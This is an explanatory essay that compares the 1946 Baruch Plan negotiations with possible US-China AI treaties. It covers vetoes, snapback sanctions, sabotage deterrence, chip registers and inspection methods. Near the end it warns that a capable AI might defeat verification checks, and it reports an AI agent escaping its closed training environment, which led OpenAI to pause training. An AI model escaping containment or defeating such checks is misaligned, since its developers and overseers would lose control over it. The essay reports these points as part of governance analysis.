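American officials would probably have bargained differently if they had known their atomic monopoly would end in 1949. Groves usually predicted the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, a figure Conant called "highly unsafe". The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated in early 1946 that a great power starting from scratch would need fifteen to twenty years, or five to seven if other countries helped it obtain specialized equipment.

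Groves based his confidence partly on a secret trust that the United States and Britain had set up to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that it controlled 97 per cent of world output. He thought that the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore, and that using it quickly would require a "revolution in extraction techniques". Because the trust was secret, Groves did not share this reasoning, and few people could challenge it. In fact the Soviet Union obtained enough uranium from Central Asia and from mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia.

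Byrnes had even weaker grounds for his view. According to a record by Hancock that Wu quotes, Byrnes told Baruch that the Russians did not seem to know much about atomic energy. He reasoned that Conant had learned nothing about their work while in Russia, so "the assumption is that they know nothing". The Soviet government was hiding a large programme, and Byrnes took its secrecy as evidence that it had little atomic work under way.

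Wu infers that such estimates encouraged the Americans to think they could obtain control on their own terms and insist on particular points. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that each year of monopoly is worth 1 to the United States and a lasting agreement is worth 8. Under the American sequence, the United States gives up its bombs after five years. If it expects the monopoly to last another twenty years, the agreement takes away fifteen of them, for a net loss of 7. If it expects only three more years, it loses none of them, because the monopoly will end before it has to give up the bombs. It could also give up the bombs at once and still gain 5, provided the other side kept the agreement.

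In these terms, the United States was protecting years of monopoly that it was never going to have when it refused to make concessions. The example leaves out the value of having more and better bombs than a rival after the monopoly ends. The United States had more than a hundred bombs in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. Many officials expected to stay ahead in any arms race, so a correct forecast of when the monopoly would end might not have changed their minds.

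A long monopoly could also be a reason to negotiate quickly. The Joint Chiefs argued that American preeminence would decline and that the United States should take all possible action before other countries had bombs. But in the same paper they warned against hurrying and saw no realistic inspection system yet, which made their call for early action hard to act on.

### If Baruch had dropped the veto clause

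Baruch's demand to suspend the veto was the easiest part of the American plan to drop, and many critics thought it worthless. Bechhoefer concluded that the demand allowed the Soviet government to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Soviet leaders could defend great-power unity, a founding principle of the United Nations, and say less about whether they would admit inspectors or give up their atomic plants.

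If Baruch had dropped the clause in the summer of 1946, Gromyko would have had to defend the Soviet position on inspection much sooner, and Skobeltsyn thought that position was weak. Moscow might then have made its autumn concessions earlier, and Britain and Canada might have supported the United States more willingly.

Two episodes in the negotiations suggest that setting aside the dispute over sanctions would not have produced an agreement. Gromyko rejected Evatt's scheme of July 1946, although it left the Soviet veto over sanctions intact. A year later the Commission postponed discussion of punishment, and the delegates still deadlocked.

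Neither episode is a perfect test. Evatt's agency would have made its own decisions without a veto, so his scheme changed more than the rule on punishment. The postponement came in July 1947, when relations were much worse. Truman had promised in March to support countries resisting communism, and the two governments were dividing Europe between them. An offer to drop the clause in June 1946 might have had a better reception.

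When Gromyko asked the Commission to remove the clause in December 1946, he did not say he would accept the rest of the American proposals. Removing it would have left the disputes over ownership, inspection and the order of disarmament unresolved, and the Soviet bomb programme would have continued.

Baruch would have found it hard to back down. Zaidi and Dafoe think his own rhetoric may have trapped him, because he had told the American public and its leaders that the plan depended on ending the veto. Yet the Senate might not have agreed to give up the veto. In 1948 its Foreign Relations Committee reported that all the great powers would vigorously oppose losing their veto over enforcement, because they would not let anyone send their troops into action without their consent. The committee was discussing the veto in general, while Baruch wanted an exception only for atomic violations, but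 its reasoning applied to both.

### What would have had to be different

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were more causes than it needed, so that removing one would not have produced an agreement. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have been enough. They suggest five ways in which history might have had to be different:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior position in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945 and his successors are more accommodating.
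- The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They are equal in both conventional and atomic forces.
- Their leaders care far more about the long term or the dangers of an arms race.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by coercion or a preventive attack.

Threatening the Soviet Union with force had supporters at the time. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Better intelligence about the Soviet programme might therefore not have helped diplomacy, because some Americans would have seen it as a reason to make concessions and others as a reason to attack before it was too late.

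The second possibility comes closest to something the governments could have negotiated. Joseph Lieberman, who wrote a history of the talks, suggested that Washington might have recognized Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence in return for some access for inspectors. Wu discusses this suggestion and calls it a hypothesis that nobody could then prove or disprove. The trade would have addressed the Soviet fear of invasion, but inspectors could still have helped American bombers find their targets. Truman would also have had to defend the trade to voters with relatives in Poland.

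Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had proposed a simpler bargain in September 1945, before the United Nations was involved. The Soviet Union would refrain from developing a bomb, and in return the Americans and British would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. An early private approach might have aroused less suspicion than a public plan backed by ten votes. But Stimson did not say how to check that the Soviet Union was keeping its promise, and the Soviet programme was already under way.

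Equality of forces is the only condition on the list that later came close to being met. Wu, writing in 1972, the year the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements to limit strategic weapons, noted that Moscow had seemed reluctant to negotiate until it reached parity. By then each country could watch the other's missile sites by satellite, so neither had to admit foreign inspectors. The agreements were also far less ambitious than the 1946 proposals, because they let both governments keep their bombs.

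It is hard to prove that the failure was overdetermined. If Stalin wanted the bomb only because Truman would keep his, and Truman kept his only because he distrusted Stalin, then the two refusals depended on each other, and a change on one side might have changed the other. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they have only one case, and that a single large shock might have changed its outcome.

But each government also had reasons to refuse that did not depend on the other's atomic policy. The Americans relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army, which would have remained in Europe even if Stalin had given up his atomic programme. The Soviet government had restricted foreigners' access to the country since long before 1945, and any effective system of control would have required it to open its territory. Zaidi and Dafoe are therefore probably right about an agreement as complete as the Baruch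 Plan. Their argument is weaker for a smaller bargain, such as a temporary halt to American bomb production in exchange for the first inspections of Soviet mines. Neither government proposed such a bargain, so the other never had to accept or refuse one.

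## Who would punish a violation of an AI agreement, and who could block it

The United States and China are the leading AI powers, and both are permanent members of the Security Council. Either could veto its own punishment for breaking an AI agreement, as the Soviet Union could have done in 1946.

The United States needs its veto more now than it did in 1946, though. When Washington asked Moscow to give up the veto then, it hardly needed its own, because most of the Council supported American positions. On 18 September 2025, by contrast, the United States vetoed a draft resolution on a ceasefire in Gaza that the other fourteen members supported. Washington and Moscow would therefore both give something up if the veto were suspended for AI.

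### What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

The Chinese government wants international bodies to do more to govern AI, but has not offered them the power to punish violations. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government published an action plan that treated the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. The plan covered shared standards, infrastructure and help for poorer countries, but contained no penalties.

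Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). When they met again in Washington in September, they agreed on a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes the announcements by the White House and China's State Council, which match closely except in terminology. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese text still used "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed on the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up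 AI safety channel* (2026).

The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In mid-November the U.S. and Chinese governments were still developing the alert channel and planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). On 17 November the next round of talks had not yet taken place. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

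An alert channel does not limit anyone's AI, so there is nothing yet to violate. Trust is also low. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI development.

### Who decides, how fast, and who can stop it

If the two countries did agree on limits, they could choose among several ways to enforce them.

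| Method | Who decides | How fast | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to the Security Council | Nine of the fifteen members, with no permanent member against | Days, if the permanent members agree | Any permanent member |
| A reversed veto, under which penalties take effect unless the Council votes to prevent them | Any state with the right to complain | 30 days in the Iran nuclear deal | Only the Council, and any permanent member can veto the attempt |
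| A coalition outside the United Nations | The members, under their own rules | Days to months | Members that refuse to take part, and outsiders that trade with the violator |
| Switches built into AI chips | Any state that holds a key | Almost at once | Nobody, unless the owner can bypass the switch |
| Threatened sabotage | Any rival | As soon as it has a plan of attack | Only the target, by defending itself or giving way |

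The first two methods have a record in nuclear cases since 2006.

### The Security Council and North Korea

The Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. It imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. North Korea kept building bombs, but other governments were all legally required to restrict trade with it.

In 2009 the Council appointed a panel of experts to report on who was breaking the sanctions, and it renewed the panel's mandate each year. By early 2024 the experts were looking into Russia's use of North Korean arms in Ukraine. On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal, while thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

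The sanctions themselves survived because they had no end date. To lift them, the Council would have had to pass another resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed. A veto preserves whatever happens when the Council does nothing, so the default set by the rules matters a great deal. If the panel had also had no end date, Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from another permanent member to close it.

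Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement outside the United Nations in October 2024. They can publish what they find, but Russia and China do not take part. An AI inspectorate whose mandate the Council had to renew regularly could lose it in the same way, most likely while investigating a permanent member.

### Iran and the reversed veto

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the default. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. Under the "snapback" clause in the Council's Resolution 2231, any participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia or China could not prevent their return with a veto, because a veto could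 only block that resolution.

The snapback avoided the legal problem that the Commission had left open in December 1946, because it did not cancel anyone's vote under the Charter. The permanent members had already voted in 2015 for penalties that would take effect if a condition was later met.

The first attempt to use the clause failed. The United States had left the deal in 2018, but it argued that it still counted as a participant when it notified the Council in August 2020 that Iran was in breach. Thirteen of the other fourteen members rejected this argument. The United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but almost every other government ignored the declaration.

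Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, tried again on 28 August 2025. On 19 September four members of the Council voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months also failed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China said the procedure was invalid, arguing that the three European governments had no right to complain because they had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not completed its procedure for settling disputes. In October Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired.

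The clause worked as its drafters intended, since neither Russia nor China could block it. But sanctions take effect only when governments apply them, and China was already buying most of Iran's exported oil. A country that disagreed with the sanctions could still decline to enforce them at its ports and banks, even without a veto.

The Iranian case is a good model for how an AI agreement could treat smaller countries. The United States and China could approve in advance a ban on selling AI chips to any state that broke the limits, and neither could later veto the ban to protect a favoured partner. The model is much weaker for the United States and China themselves. In 2015 the permanent members gave up their power to shield Iran, but none agreed to penalties against itself. Under a similar AI agreement, China would have to approve sanctions on itself in advance, and they would start whenever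 the United States complained. Each government might also fear that the other would complain for unrelated reasons, such as a trade dispute.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with its own enforcement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks artificial superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks) could wipe out humanity. Their treaty would limit the computing power used to train AI and restrict research that might lead to superintelligence.

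An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would run the agreement and decide by consensus. When one party complained about another, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware.

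Such a coalition could put great pressure on a third country. Its members would refuse to sell AI chips to states outside it, and few companies can make those chips.

If the United States or China were accused, however, it would be one of only two judges. It could block both a finding against itself and a surprise inspection of a suspected site, since both require the Executive Council's consensus. The draft arguably gives a great power more protection here than the Soviet Union was asking for by July 1947, when it had accepted that no state should have a veto over a control body's daily operations.

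The draft avoids this veto in two ways. First, before any violation occurs, both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve in writing any training run that uses more than 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations. (DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 300 times as many, and runs above 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal.) Either country could therefore stop a project by refusing to sign. Unlike a veto over punishment, which protects a state that wants to go ahead, this power would hold that state back. But it would not stop a government from training a model in secret without asking for approval.

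The second way is self-help, in which any party with "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take Protective Actions without waiting for the Executive Council, although it should normally try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. Since the review would also need consensus, the United States could veto a finding that an American strike was unjustified.

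Scher and colleagues base this right on Article 51 of the Charter, as the American delegation did in July 1946, and argue that self-defence may require acting before an attack. The promise not to retaliate is hard to believe. If American missiles destroyed a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government would be under great pressure to respond, even if it had signed the agreement.

The United States and China can impose economic penalties on each other without an international vote, but these penalties have been costly for both, which gave each a reason to stop. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In October 2025, China announced much wider controls on exports of rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend their latest measures for a year.

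### Leaving the agreement

A government might withdraw from the agreement before breaking its limits, to escape punishment. Three years before its first nuclear test, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans most countries from having nuclear weapons.

Under the MIRI draft, a party could leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to send its large groups of AI chips abroad or make them permanently inoperable. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after it left. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice and does not make a departing state give up its chemical industry.

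Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposed four months' notice instead. He imagined a country outside the agreement that had obtained enough chips to match the leaders and was starting to build a data centre to house the chips. The fastest large AI data centre so far had taken about four months to build, so members would have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. He also assumed that the great powers would face only minor material penalties for a violation and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

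The two proposals guard against different dangers. A long notice period with disarmament at the end makes open withdrawal almost useless to a state that wants to race, so that state has more reason to stay in the agreement and cheat. An easy exit reduces the temptation to cheat but may lead members to withdraw in quick succession, since each would fear being the last to resume work. For a member seven months behind the leader, roughly where Finke puts China, noticing even a few weeks late that the leader had restarted would matter.

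### Switches in the chips

Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic safeguard that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's large chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. Alternatively, every new chip could need regular approval from several countries to keep working.

Such switches would let one side punish a violation without holding a vote, assembling an army or relying on sanctions that a third country could ignore. The violator could not veto its punishment, because the other side would already hold the means to carry it out. This comes closer to the swift and certain punishment Baruch wanted than anything available to him in 1946.

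A shutdown switch would work only on chips that contained it and whose owners could not remove it. The larger difficulty is that a rival government could use the switch for blackmail. Hospitals, banks and armies increasingly depend on AI, and the threat to turn off their systems would be powerful during a crisis over Taiwan. Requiring both governments to agree before any chip shut down would prevent this, but it would also restore the violator's veto.

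### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang thought that a form of punishment might develop without any treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of the AI company Scale AI. They argued that if a great power tried to build an AI that could dominate its rivals, the rivals would sabotage the project first. Every government would know this, so each would hesitate to start. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

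Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to stop a rival's project before it is finished. They would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. The rival could back down at each step. No council would have to authorize these actions, so no state could veto them.

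*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers such a regime a possible default, since governments could drift into it without negotiating. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that leading AI projects are easy targets because their data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and because security at most AI companies is lax.

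MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that a state would know when to attack. Hendrycks had suggested a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. MIRI replies that companies approach this point gradually, through models that help their researchers a little more each year, so there may be no moment that clearly justifies an attack. A foreign government would also have to judge a model's abilities from outside, though even its developers cannot predict them well. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises a similar objection.

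Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it cannot detect without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said precisely how devastating the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat.

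The second doubt is whether sabotage would stop a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those within its reach, according to MIRI. If someone corrupted an AI company's training run, the company could go back to an earlier saved copy. In the war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed down but continued.

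Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raised a problem that would remain even if sabotage usually worked. A state that gives up its AI project loses the project, and so does a state that keeps going until a rival destroys it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 to a government and that sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. If it loses nothing but the project, it may as well try, apart from the money it spends. To deter it, its rivals must threaten a further loss C, large enough that

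0.9 × C ≥ 0.1 × 100,

which means a C of at least 11. If sabotage works only half the time, C must be 100. The less reliable the sabotage, the more the attackers must threaten to destroy besides the project, and the closer they come to threatening war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even against a government determined to continue. The government would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. If it continued despite warnings and lesser attacks, its rivals would also have clearer evidence of its intentions.

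Other RAND researchers draw nearly the opposite lesson from nuclear history. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive disruption, so that a rival gains less by attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening AI projects could look like a drastic escalation, because it removes the rival's means of stopping them. Resilience is reassuring if governments mainly fear being attacked, but alarming if they mainly fear that someone else will finish first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint, which would give the rival some reason not to fear a hardened project.

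Deterrence might also be short-lived. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to hold each other back as chips and algorithms improve, and that their threats may eventually lead to escalation.

### Whether a veto would matter for AI

Acheson objected in 1946 that a veto is irrelevant when a great power breaks the treaty. His objection is at least as strong for the United States and China now. Both have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have then, so a war to enforce an AI treaty would be even more dangerous. Cyberattacks are now an option between war and doing nothing, but a government can launch them, like a war, without the Security Council's approval.

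States with enough force have not waited for the Council in other cases either. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, three months before the sanctions returned, and the United States joined in nine days later. Neither had the Council's authorization. The Council's vote matters most when enforcement depends on countries that will not fight. Britain, France and Germany still used the snapback after the strikes because it gave many other governments a legal ground for cutting off trade.

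A vote on punishment is less useful when there is less warning. The consultants of 1946 had counted on about a year, but estimates for AI vary widely. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest an intelligence recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, while David Abecassis of MIRI has argued it might take days or weeks. If it took six months, a 30-day snapback would leave five months for sanctions to work, which is a short time. If it took three weeks, the project would finish before the sanctions began. Even the faster procedure in the MIRI draft allows nearly a week for an explanation before the Executive Council has to decide anything.

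The seizure of an atomic plant would have been obvious, but a data centre secretly training a forbidden model may look from outside like one answering customers' questions. A government that attacked the data centre based on its own intelligence might be wrong, as the United States was about Iraqi weapons in 2003, and other countries would have no good way to tell. They would be much more likely to support penalties if inspectors they trusted had found a violation.

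Scher and colleagues reduce the burden of proof as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report did. Their draft treats any unauthorized AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what its owners intended. Inspectors would still have to enter a facility to measure its computing power, and the draft lets the United States and China each refuse a surprise inspection.

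The 1946 objection therefore holds only for the veto over punishing a great power, which the United States and China could probably keep without weakening an AI agreement much. A veto over inspections or findings of fact could leave other governments unable to tell a violation from a false accusation until it was too late to act.

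## Who would stop first: order and inspection in an AI agreement

Inspectors can tell a violation from a false accusation only if both governments have already let them in. Each government would therefore have to reveal things, and perhaps give things up, before knowing whether the other would do the same. In 1946 the Americans wanted to start with uranium, then move to the plants, and deal with the bombs last. An AI agreement could follow a similar order.

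| Step in 1946 | AI counterpart | Who reveals or loses more |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of uranium and thorium | Register of advanced chips | China, which would have to declare smuggled and home-made chips |
| Control of reactors and separation plants | Inspection of data centres | The United States, whose companies have more to lose from theft |
| End of bomb production | Limit on training new models | Whoever is ahead, who can no longer extend the lead |
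| Disposal of bombs | Withdrawal of models above the limit | Whoever has the strongest models |

China would reveal more at the start, as the Soviet Union would have in 1946, but the United States would take a serious risk as soon as inspectors entered its data centres.

### Counting the chips

Companies train the most capable models on thousands of specialized chips, so inspectors who knew where the chips were would know where to look for forbidden training. Finding uranium takes geological surveys, but new chips should be easy to count because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones.

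The chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police look for them, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

An accurate Chinese register would have to list chips that Chinese buyers obtained in breach of American export controls, and the output of Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei, which the United States can only estimate. The United States could use this information to tighten its controls and then leave the agreement. Wallace made the same objection to the uranium survey in 1946. The American register would be longer but would reveal less, since American companies announce their largest data centres and publish much of their spending on them. Its main secrets would be the chips that belong to intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories.

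A chip can also help to prove where it is. A computer at a known place sends it a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The method fails if the owner can extract the chip's secret code and answer from another machine.

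This technology is close to ready. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Trust is a bigger obstacle than engineering. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that one of its chips contained tracking and shutdown functions, which the company denied. Beijing would be reluctant to rely on a register that ran on American software. Inspectors could instead read serial numbers in the data centres, which would be slower but would not require China to trust Nvidia.

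### The thresholds in the 2025 draft

Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations and impose a ban above 10<sup>24</sup>. They base both thresholds on the amount of computing because inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and the hours they run.

The upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low. They also expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at the limit more capable over time. Governments could change both limits during the negotiations or afterwards.

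The draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in training. At that rate, 16 chips would take roughly 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A small unmonitored group could therefore do some training that needed approval, but could not realistically do any that was banned outright.

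To reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in three months, a violator would need about 320 chips. They would cost $10 million at the 2025 price and use no more electricity than a large office building, so they would be far easier to hide than Hanford. But the resulting model would have had less training than the two from 2025. To reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the same time, the violator would need about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts of power, which foreign intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing.

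A low limit leaves a margin for error because a small secret project gains little. The margin shrinks as algorithms improve, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better algorithms and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This is the least convincing part of their system. The consultants of 1946 already disliked the idea of inspectors keeping track of scientists, and a new training method may fit into a few pages of notes.

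### Two orders of steps

Under the draft, members would locate existing chips, track new ones as factories produced them and monitor how owners used both. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could replace some visits and distinguish more finely between safe and forbidden work. An appendix describes stages by which governments could move from present conditions to the full agreement.

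Scher and colleagues thought the system would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, so the limit on training would not have to wait for the new devices. They also wanted governments to act soon, because the longer governments delay, the more likely it is that chips will spread, more factories will be able to make them, or AI will speed up AI research.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an order closer to the American one of 1946. The United States, China and other countries that can make advanced chips would first negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Owners of large computing facilities would report their use to the agency as well as to their own governments. Engineers would then update the hardware to report directly to the agency. The members would agree on a legal limit only after that, and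 the agency could lower it later if better algorithms made it too high.

The leader could keep training stronger models throughout the reporting stage. If the new hardware took three years to install, it would gain three more years of progress before accepting any limit, while everyone else was already disclosing their computing. China might see this as a repeat of the Baruch Plan, though it could also keep training in the meantime. The early limit in the 2025 draft would remove the leader's advantage, but governments would have to accept it while the checks were still crude.

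### What inspectors would see

The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would help American bombers find their targets. Rivals might still use information from inspections to sabotage or bomb data centres, but large data centres are hard to conceal anyway. Theft is a greater worry because a trained model, unlike plutonium, can be copied. The model consists of numbers called weights. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive that an inspector could carry in a pocket.

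In 1946 inspection mainly threatened the Soviet Union, which was behind the United States in developing atomic weapons. Under an AI agreement, American companies would have the most to fear from inspection. They have the strongest models, so they would lose more if inspectors copied the weights or learned the training methods.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing, as the majority did for atomic plants in 1947. The study describes six layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, which could record each chip's activity for confidential analysis. Two use external devices to monitor the chips. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with employees and national intelligence agencies. The features inside the chips might eventually leave the least room for error, but governments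 would have to trust whoever designed them.

Inspectors could check a training record without taking a copy of the model. The company would save copies of the weights at regular intervals and give the inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each copy. Changing even one number in a copy would change its fingerprint, but nobody could work out the weights from the fingerprint. The inspectors would later choose a random interval, and a sealed computer that both sides had examined would repeat that part of the training. The computer would reveal only whether the result matched the next saved copy. Different chips can round numbers slightly differently, so the inspectors would have to accept results that were close enough. They would also need to check that the company had not done other training on the same chips.

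Random sampling would keep the work manageable. If 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre are doing forbidden work and inspectors examine 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all of the offending chips is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. But sampling works only for chips on the register, so it would not find a secret data centre.

Inspectors would also have to tell training from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues would first find out whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, has made that distinction harder. Most of the computing can go into the attempts, and a chip producing them does much the same work as one running a model for customers. The consultants of 1946 had a similar difficulty with reactors.

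Inspectors could count chips and interview employees now, but engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test some of the devices for verifying an agreement when *Verifying International Agreements on AI* appeared in 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of each tool and lists those that need early research to be ready in time. It also warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat. Atomic inspectors did not face this problem, because plutonium cannot tamper with instruments. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it.

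### Whether the leader could keep its strongest models

Truman did not want to throw away the American "gun" until he was sure that others could not arm. Under the 2025 draft, the United States, as the leader in AI, could keep its present models both before and after the controls were working. The draft limits new training, and people could continue to use existing AI for permitted purposes.

This makes the agreement easier for Washington to accept but preserves the United States' advantage at the moment of signing. Beijing could complain, as Gromyko did, that the other side treated an unequal situation as normal. But the inequality would be much smaller than in 1946. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. China would also keep capable models of its own, whereas the Soviet Union would have had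 no bombs while the United States still had them.

The larger risk comes before the agreement takes effect. If governments announced that large training runs would become illegal on 1 January, every company would have a reason to finish its biggest run in December. The United States kept making bombs during the Baruch negotiations for a similar reason. Governments could reduce the rush by stopping the largest runs on the day they announced the talks, but no government would want to stop without a way to check that the others had stopped too.

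An agreement could go further and require companies to delete their strongest models. Inspectors could watch a company erase a disk, but could not prove that it had kept no copy elsewhere. Plutonium is easier to track, though still imperfectly, because moving it does not create more of it. A company that stopped selling a model but kept the files would resemble a country that broke up its bomb casings and stored the plutonium. The delegates had the same problem with the word "destruction" in 1947.

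A hidden copy of a model would still need chips to run on. Sixteen unregistered chips might be enough to run a large model for a small group, but not to run the thousands of simultaneous copies a government might want for AI research or cyberattacks. Controls on chips would therefore limit the use of hidden models too, though less reliably than they limit training.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

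In late 2026 two leading American AI companies began publicly discussing the point at which AI becomes dangerous. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed using a measure called perplexity. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most of a modern AI model's abilities come from training it to predict a very large body of text, so how well it predicts is a good guide to its general intelligence.

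The calculation starts with a text that the model has not seen. Software divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>).

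A lower number means better predictions. Perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>, so a log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

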